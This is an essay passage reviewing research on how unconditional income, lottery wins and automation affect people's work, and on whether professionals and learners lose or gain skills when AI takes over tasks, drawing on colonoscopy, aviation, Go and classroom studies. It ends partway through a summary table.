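A gift of money makes people richer without changing their hourly pay, so it can isolate the income effect. The American non-profit OpenResearch led one of the largest trials of this kind, which Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. The trial gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 at the start, and the larger payment was equal to 40 percent of the average household's income.

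According to the September 2025 revision of the paper, recipients worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, a drop of about 5 percent. The share of recipients with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower, and their partners cut back by about as much as they did. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. The effect grew over the study, though recipients may have begun to catch up as the payments ended.

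Some of the smaller trials that Vivalt and colleagues review found no clear effect on employment. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, 1,067 people received $400 a month for nine months and didn't work significantly less. People who know that the money will soon stop have good reason to keep a job, and $1,000 a month is not enough for most Americans to live on. These trials can therefore show whether people work less when the pressure to earn eases, but not what they would do if it disappeared for good.

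### Lottery winners

A large lottery prize comes closer to permanent freedom from work, because the winner can live on the money for years. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow 200,937 Swedish lottery players of working age. Most had won very little, which made them a good comparison group for the few who won a lot.

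A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced winners' work by 1.3 hours a week, or 4 percent. That sum was nearly six times a typical Swede's annual disposable income. Winners reduced their hours almost immediately, and their earnings stayed lower for more than ten years. For each million kronor won, the share of winners in work fell by about two percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation, so most seem to have kept the same job and worked slightly shorter hours.

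American lottery winners responded more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) estimate that each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduces what a household earns from work by about 50 cents. Higher-income households cut their earnings by more than poorer ones did. This is some evidence against the idea that people only give up jobs they hate, since better-paid jobs are generally more pleasant and interesting.

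The Swedish and American estimates are hard to compare directly because one measures the response to a whole prize and the other measures the response to income in a particular period. The countries' tax systems also differ. Still, in both countries the winners as a group kept earning money from work. Lottery players don't perfectly represent people in general, although the Swedish players had similar incomes to other people of their age and sex.

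### What people did with the free time

The recipients in the OpenResearch trial used a phone app to record how they spent their days. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, they did about 12 minutes less paid work a day than the comparison group and spent 5 more minutes driving. Vivalt and colleagues found that leisure, alone or with others, took up the largest share of the time gained. They could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. People under 30 may have studied a little more, but the evidence is weak.

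Individual recipients made very different choices, which the averages don't show. OpenResearch describes a father called Nathan who cut his 50-hour week in half to be with his four-year-old son. They went fishing, gardened, fixed cars and played Pokémon Go. Another recipient, Shawn, had been working 72 hours a week and wanted to start a music company. He decided to take a break, and told the researchers that he was enjoying it and hadn't really been doing anything except playing a game.

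Shawn's story looks like a loss of ambition, the kind of laziness that matters most to the later steps of the argument. The recipients as a group showed no such loss. They were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks than the comparison group, although they were not measurably more likely to have started a business. A second set of OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, on attitudes to work, reports that the payments made recipients see work as more important to both individuals and society. Intending to start a business takes no effort, so it is weak evidence of ambition, but these findings do count against the idea that free money makes people stop caring about work.

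### The decline of physical work

Machines took over most heavy work generations ago, so physical effort can be compared over a much longer period. *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity* (Church, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) estimated how much energy Americans used at work by combining employment statistics with the typical demands of each kind of job. Almost half the jobs in private industry required at least moderate physical activity in the early 1960s, but fewer than a fifth did fifty years later. Over the same period, the energy an average worker used on the job fell by more than 100 calories a day.

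People have chosen to replace part of this effort by jogging, lifting weights and joining gyms. In the US National Health Interview Survey, the share of adults who reported enough leisure-time aerobic exercise to meet the official guidelines rose from about 44 percent in 2008 to about 54 percent in 2018. Roughly half an hour of brisk walking burns 100 calories, so someone who exercises regularly can make up for most of the loss.

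But nearly half of adults fell short of the guidelines even in 2018, and people probably overstate their exercise in surveys. A physically demanding job keeps everyone who does it active, whether or not they enjoy it, while exercise depends on having time, money and inclination. Once the effort became optional, some people grew fitter than their grandparents and others became almost completely sedentary, a split that can't be seen in an average for the whole population.

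Something similar might happen to mental effort if robots did all the thinking. Some people would study mathematics for pleasure, as some now run marathons, and many wouldn't bother. The comparison is imperfect, because people exercise partly for their health, and doctors, schools and governments have spent decades telling them to. Nobody yet knows whether people would feel an equally strong reason to exercise their minds. The decline in physical work also left plenty of other work to do, and many people who stopped doing manual labour moved to desk jobs that needed more education.

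### Why cash is an imperfect stand-in for robots

People in the cash trials and lottery studies could always go back to work, and other people still needed and valued what they did. A nurse who wins the lottery knows that her ward is short-staffed. If robots did everything, she would have no job to return to and no patients who needed her, and she would lose the status that comes with being good at work other people value.

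Robots would also change the substitution effect. Over the past century, rising wages gave people a reason to keep working as they became richer. If robots could do any job more cheaply, human wages might fall a long way, and people would then lose little pay by taking an hour off. The income and substitution effects would both push them towards working less. The fact that people have kept working since 1930 may therefore be too reassuring.

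Leisure might also be more attractive if everyone had more of it. A recipient who stops working on Tuesdays may find that all his friends are busy, which limits what he can do with the day. If they were free too, he might work even less. But people who were all free could also organise choirs, sports leagues and amateur science together, and those can be hard work.

The prizes were also far too small to compare with what robots could provide. If the relationship found in the Swedish study held for prizes of any size, the average winner would have to win about 25 million kronor, or $3.5 million, to stop working altogether. Hardly anyone in the study won close to that, so there is little evidence about what happens when people have everything they could want.

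Even a much larger prize would leave some everyday jobs for people to do. When Nathan fixed cars with his son, the cars still needed fixing. If a robot could have fixed them in ten minutes, Nathan and his son might have carried on for pleasure, as people still go fishing when they could buy fish at a shop, or they might have gone inside and let the robot do the work.

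## Do trained people lose skills that a machine takes over?

Trained people can lose skills that a machine takes over, especially if they stop practising them, but professionals have reported or feared this loss far more often than researchers have measured it. In the best-known measurement, experienced Polish doctors who had used AI for a few months found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before they started using it. A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, and professional Go players improved after machines overtook them.

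### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how a machine that does most of a job can leave people less able to do the rest. She was writing about operators of industrial processes, such as those in a chemical plant.

Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with what Bainbridge, quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Most of the time the operator only watches, so he gets little practice. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After some years of watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner.

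The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. He needs manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what caused the fault. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to controlling, so even a well-practised operator starts late.

Suppose an operator used to deal with 1,000 disturbances a year, 50 of them difficult, and a machine takes over the 950 easy ones. He now gets a twentieth of the practice, and every case he sees is difficult. He will fail in a larger share of his cases even if he is as skilled as ever, because the easy cases are gone. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't prove that he has lost any skill. To measure skill loss, researchers have to test people on the same kind of cases they handled before the machine arrived.

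Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

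Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

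The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, while the doctors were getting used to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of the 795 patients examined before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of the 648 examined without AI afterwards (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, a relative drop of about 21 percent. If the two groups were equally likely to have adenomas, roughly one patient in 17 went home with a growth that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

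Because the date decided whether the AI was on, the study avoids the problem of doctors using it for easy patients and working alone only on hard ones.

When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That was better than the 22.4 percent they found with it off, but no better than their rate before they had any AI help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such systems, because the doctors working without AI in those trials may already have been doing worse than usual.

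### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The workload rose after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

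The patients also differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower in the second period. However, they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

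The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two thirds of those. The women had started with an unusually high rate, as had the centre with the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an exceptionally good three months may simply have been followed by more ordinary ones.

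The doctors were also still getting plenty of practice. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than before, so it would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the result is more like the lapses in effort that Liu and colleagues reported after ten minutes of AI help than the loss of skill in Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator.

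In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Doctor and AI together could then perform better overall. This is less reassuring for a patient examined when the AI is off, so van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise without it.

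Three of the study's researchers call it "hypothesis-generating" in their reply and ask for better trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

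| Doctors | Before AI | AI available, switched on | AI available, switched off | After the clinics removed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No data |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | No data | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | No data | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians did about as well after the AI as before it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with its help, and their average afterwards was still somewhat higher than at the start. This remaining gain disappeared once the researchers took into account which doctor did each examination. Some of those who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

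Pedersen and colleagues think both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow may look less carefully today, then recover the habit once the AI is permanently gone. The Norwegian researchers also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a decline in spotting the smallest growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

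The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they hadn't come to rely on it and had little to lose when it was taken away. The trial also included only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a moderate decline. Three got worse and three got better, and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent.

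A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in doctors' performance on unaided examinations. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

### "My intuition is rusting"

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that expertise gradually erodes under AI. That study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), describes the first year that staff at a North American hospital system spent with a program that plans radiation treatment. A plan has to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the healthy organs around it. The program drafts one, and the staff review and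 adjust it.

The study's 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people think aloud as they worked. By the hospital's own measures, planning with the program was 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better.

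The researchers did see behaviour change. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped after one or two, because the program's plan looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often immediately sensed that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

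The only test of that claim was informal. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the program. They succeeded, but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong for an exercise with a couple of people and no earlier timing on the same case for comparison. The study provides good evidence that specialists felt their skills were declining and some evidence that they had stopped doing things that maintain those skills, but very little evidence of how much skill they lost.

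It also describes some simple remedies. One participant made at least one plan a week without the program. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed what the program would produce before they ran it, and the closest guess won a coffee. When participants discussed setting aside time for manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Manual practice might slow them down less than he thought. If staff planned one case in ten by hand, they would give up about a tenth of the time saved and still be about 13.5 percent faster.

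### Fear of losing skills

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. A separate international survey, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked specialists in lung procedures how they perceive the risk and what might reduce it.

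These surveys show what clinicians expect, and their expectations could be wrong in either direction. A doctor may read about the Polish study and start to notice hesitations she has always had. Another may lose skill without realising it, because the AI catches what he misses. The students who searched circuit boards with a robot, for example, missed more defects but didn't feel they had tried any less.

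Lenharo also reports a case in which people had clearly forgotten how to do some of their work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The system wasn't AI, and it had been doing those tasks for years, longer than studies of newer tools have run. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that early studies of AI don't establish a decline that persists after the help is removed.

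### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have used capable autopilots for decades, so they are a better guide to long-term effects. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation the pilots could use.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

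A pilot can practise many of the mental tasks while the autopilot is on by working out where the aircraft is and what it should do next, then checking the answer against the display. The physicist's coffee bet uses the same principle, in which people make their own judgement first but the machine still does the work. The simulator study can't show that daydreaming caused the poorer performance, though, because weaker pilots may also be more likely to lose concentration.

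Pilots can lose their hand-flying skills when they don't practice them. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The Polish study cites these results as a similar effect of automation. But long-haul pilots would get less practice at landing even without an autopilot, because each flight lasts many hours and has only one landing. The comparison is good evidence that lack of practice harms the skill, but weaker evidence about how much of the harm comes from the machine.

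### Retirement

Retired people offer a useful comparison because they stop practising their work without a machine taking it over. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Rohwedder and Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States and a dozen European countries. In countries where pension rules encouraged earlier retirement, people of that age remembered fewer words from a list they had just heard.

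People often retire when their health or memory is already failing, which makes retirement look more harmful than it is. Pension rules help avoid this problem because a national pension age doesn't depend on any one person's memory. But countries with different pensions also differ in schooling, health and the kinds of jobs people do, and these differences may explain some of the gap.

Studies that follow individuals give a more mixed picture. *Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Function* (Xue, Cadar and colleagues, 2018) tracked 3,433 British civil servants and found that their memory for words declined 38 percent faster after retirement than before it. Their reasoning and verbal fluency showed no such change. *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning* (Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues, 2012) used American employers' early-retirement offers to estimate how retiring affects cognition.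 It found no clear effect on white-collar workers and, if anything, a benefit for blue-collar workers.

What people do instead may help explain the difference. Someone who leaves a repetitive factory job may spend more of the day reading, talking and solving problems than he did at work. The same could be true of someone whose robot takes over a dull job.

These studies measure general abilities, while the colonoscopy and pilot studies measure particular skills. A retired accountant may remember word lists as well as ever but have forgotten how to close a set of books. The evidence that people lose skills they don't practise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that giving up work weakens general mental abilities.

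### Go players

Professional players of Go, a board game harder for computers to master than chess, are the strongest counterexample. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Within a couple of years, anyone could download a program that played better than any human.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' decisions became significantly better. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

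Go programs didn't take over the players' work. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so professionals still have to find every move themselves. Afterward, they can compare their moves with the ones the program would have played. They therefore get as much practice as before and far better feedback. The dosimetrists, by contrast, usually saw the program's plan before making their own.

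Some of the improvement may be imitation. Players can memorise a program's usual openings without understanding them, and a program will rate moves highly if they resemble its own. But imitation is still a gain in capability, because the players have to remember and use those moves without help.

The example is also unusual because people want to watch humans play Go. A patient having a colonoscopy wants any growth found, and gains nothing extra if the doctor finds it without a machine. If the public had lost interest in human players, professionals would have had less reason to keep practising. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

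### How often, how fast and how much it matters

Whether people lose a skill depends first on how often they still use it. Go players use their skills in every game, while long-haul pilots may land by hand only a few times a month. Employers can schedule practice, but it sometimes puts other people at risk. The Norwegian results suggest that a less experienced doctor who switches off the AI to practise will miss some polyps, so it may be better for her to use a simulator or recorded examinations.

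Some skills also fade faster than others. The pilots retained their manual skills better than their cognitive ones, and the accountants forgot procedures they must once have known by heart. A general test of competence might therefore miss the skills someone has lost. For example, a pilot who flies a smooth approach in the simulator may still struggle when an instrument fails.

A lost skill does less damage if it comes back quickly, and people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. How quickly they need to relearn it depends on how much warning they get. If the planning program at a cancer hospital stopped working, dosimetrists might have days to recover their skills while patients waited. A pilot whose automation fails near the ground may have less than a minute, so the pilot needs to have the skill already.

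Finally, losing a skill does harm only if someone still needs it. Engineers lost little when they forgot how to use slide rules, because calculators are cheap and easy to replace. Expert judgement is harder to give up safely because, as Denton and colleagues point out, people need expertise to supervise an AI and correct its output. A dosimetrist who no longer draws up treatment plans by hand still has to recognise a bad one, and she may have learned to do that by drawing up plans.

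## Do beginners still learn when a machine can do the task?

Beginners can still learn when a machine can do the task, as long as they keep doing the part of the work that teaches them. In experiments, people who took finished answers from an AI mostly learned less than people who worked without it. People who got hints or explanations generally learned about as much as those who worked without AI, and in one trial students learned more from an AI tutor than from a class. But researchers tested almost all of these learners within minutes or months, so nobody knows what happens to people who use AI throughout their education.

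### Why beginners are a separate case

A dosimetrist who lets a program draft her treatment plans used to draw them up by hand. Her trainee may review the program's plans from his first week and never draw one up himself, so he would have no earlier skill to return to. Some dosimetrists in the study by Ehsan and colleagues noticed that they had got slower, but the trainee couldn't notice this because he would have no earlier speed to compare with.

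A beginner's loss is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare an experienced doctor's results with her own from before the AI arrived, but a beginner has no such record, so they have to compare him with similar beginners who learned without the machine. Unless the machine is assigned at random, the two groups may differ from the start.

The same help can also harm a beginner more than an expert. An accountant who multiplies with a calculator skips practice she no longer needs, while a child who does the same may skip the practice that would have taught him to multiply. But not all effort helps a beginner learn. Searching for a lost textbook teaches a student no algebra, so a machine that found the book would leave him more time to study.

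### Higher marks in practice, lower marks in the exam

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems that teachers had written, then took an exam without books, laptops or any other help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

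The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some used their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints rather than the answer. The average scores below, out of 100, come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

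| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those with only their textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well. The 17 percent gap is about five points out of 100, though the margin of error puts it anywhere from roughly one point to ten.

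Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Both versions narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but it was back to normal in the exam.

### Copying or being misled

GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Its errors of reasoning on a practice problem could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, but they did not measurably lower students' scores on the matching exam problem.

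The errors did lower practice scores, and arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as faulty reasoning. High school students should catch an arithmetic error if they are following the working, so many of them probably weren't following it. Their most common message to GPT Base, "What is the answer?", also suggests this.

This evidence for copying is good but not conclusive. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no loss, so the model's errors may also have contributed to the lower exam scores. A newer model would make far fewer errors, but it would also make copying more rewarding, since the practice scores counted towards students' grades.

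### What the guided tutor did differently

In one 11th-grade problem, students had to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked GPT Base for the answer, it would typically give the solution. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask for the student's own work first or, if the student hadn't started, to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. It also had a note from the teachers about a likely mistake, reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

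Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13 percent more time with the tool than students using GPT Base. Over the four sessions, the GPT Tutor students increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt.

However, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct solutions, so it rarely misled anyone. We can't tell from the experiment how much each change mattered. Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments provide some evidence. Their assistant also had the correct solutions, and people still did worse after using it, so accurate answers are evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

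Students who got hints from GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but they did no better in the exam than students who had worked through the same problems with a textbook.

Hints also work only if the learner can't easily get the answer elsewhere. A teacher and a staff member watched every class to make sure nobody opened another website. A student doing homework alone could close the tutor and ask an ordinary chatbot.

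### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn at work usually do so unsupervised. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year and most had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

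The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other code runs. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. The other half had the same instructions and could search the web. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the loss in the Turkish exam, where scores fell by 17 percent in relative terms, or about five points.

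In return, the programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 of them completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 without it did not.

The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from how Trio works, so people had to understand Trio to fix them. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more by working through these errors. If they are right, people who learn by having an AI write their code will be worst at finding faults, the skill they most need for checking that code.

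Several people in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Some said they had felt "lazy".

### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
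| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33 percent. The other 12 averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI, so the whole loss came from half of the people who had the assistant.

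As in the fractions experiments, though, people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking questions protected the other half's learning. The groups were also tiny, and the one with the best score had only two people.

Even so, the table suggests that not all extra effort helps people learn. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and learned the least. Shen and Tamkin also found that people who typed out the AI's code by hand, which takes effort but doesn't require understanding the code, scored no better than people who pasted it.

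The instructions may have made participants learn less. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so nobody had much reason to study Trio for its own sake. A programmer who expected to use it every day might have asked more questions, though an employer's deadline might discourage that.

Many people also find it hard to avoid using the assistant. In an early pilot of the study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still used it.

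### Customer-support workers during an outage

Some workers seem to have learned from an AI even though they could copy its suggestions. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' written questions about business software. The firm gradually introduced an AI that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

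Agents using the AI resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. These figures measure performance with the AI's help, so they don't show whether agents learned anything beyond clicking on suggestions.

To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened when the software failed for a few minutes or hours. One month after getting the AI, agents handled chats during outages only about as fast as they had before getting it. After three months, they were faster during outages than they had been before the AI. This improvement appeared in agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not in those who had often ignored them.

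The evidence is noisier than it seems. During outages, agents' chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the AI, but when the AI was working they were only 10 to 15 percent shorter. This is more likely because outages happened to coincide with easier chats than because agents did better without the AI. The researchers also recorded only how long each of these chats took, not whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

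These agents also kept practising, because they still had to write a large share of their replies themselves. On a normal day the AI offered no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and agents followed only about 38 percent of the suggestions they did get.

### An AI tutor against a class

A machine can also teach and leave the task to the student. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Half of the students studied one topic with an AI tutor while the others studied it in class, and the groups swapped the following week for a second topic. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* reports that students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

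*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the published version, compared the tutor with a strong alternative, an active-learning class in which students spend much of the time working on problems instead of listening to a lecture.

The tutor took over the teacher's job, but the students still had to answer the questions, so the trial did not test whether they can learn without hard work. The trial also covered only their first encounter with each topic. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers recommend using such tutors to introduce new material, so that teachers can spend class time on advanced problems and group work.

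Other trials of AI teaching give similar but more modest results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, which had 274 participants, people who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for people who got no help. In *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of trials in simulated surgery, trainees taught by AI did about as well as those taught by experts on one measure of skill and slightly better on another, though the evidence for that advantage was weak. Trainees also found the AI more distracting.

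GPT Tutor brought no gain in the Turkish exam, perhaps because it had less to add. The students had already covered the topic in an earlier lesson, and a teacher had just reviewed it with them. The Harvard students were learning their topic for the first time, so good explanations could help them more.

### Calculators in schools

Schools faced an earlier version of this question when pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 studies. In most grades, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became slightly better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

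Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. Students who learned with calculators did better on tests that allowed them. On tests that didn't, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered students' skills.

These results are reassuring about arithmetic because they include tests taken without the machine. The fourth-grade exception makes sense, since children that age are still learning long calculations on paper and older students have mostly finished. But it is a single finding, and Ellington's analysis didn't repeat it.

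A calculator also leaves the student much more to do than a chatbot does. To work out how many buses a school trip needs, a student with a calculator must still decide to divide the number of children by the number of seats on each bus, and then realize that 6.2 means seven buses. A chatbot can do all of this from a photograph of the question. The teachers in these studies also kept teaching arithmetic by hand, so the calculator seldom replaced practice.

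### Answers, hints, examples and feedback

The AI studies differ in the help they gave and in how soon they tested people without it.

| Study | What the machine supplied | When people worked without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Full solutions, often wrong | Later in the same 90-minute session | Worse than with a textbook |
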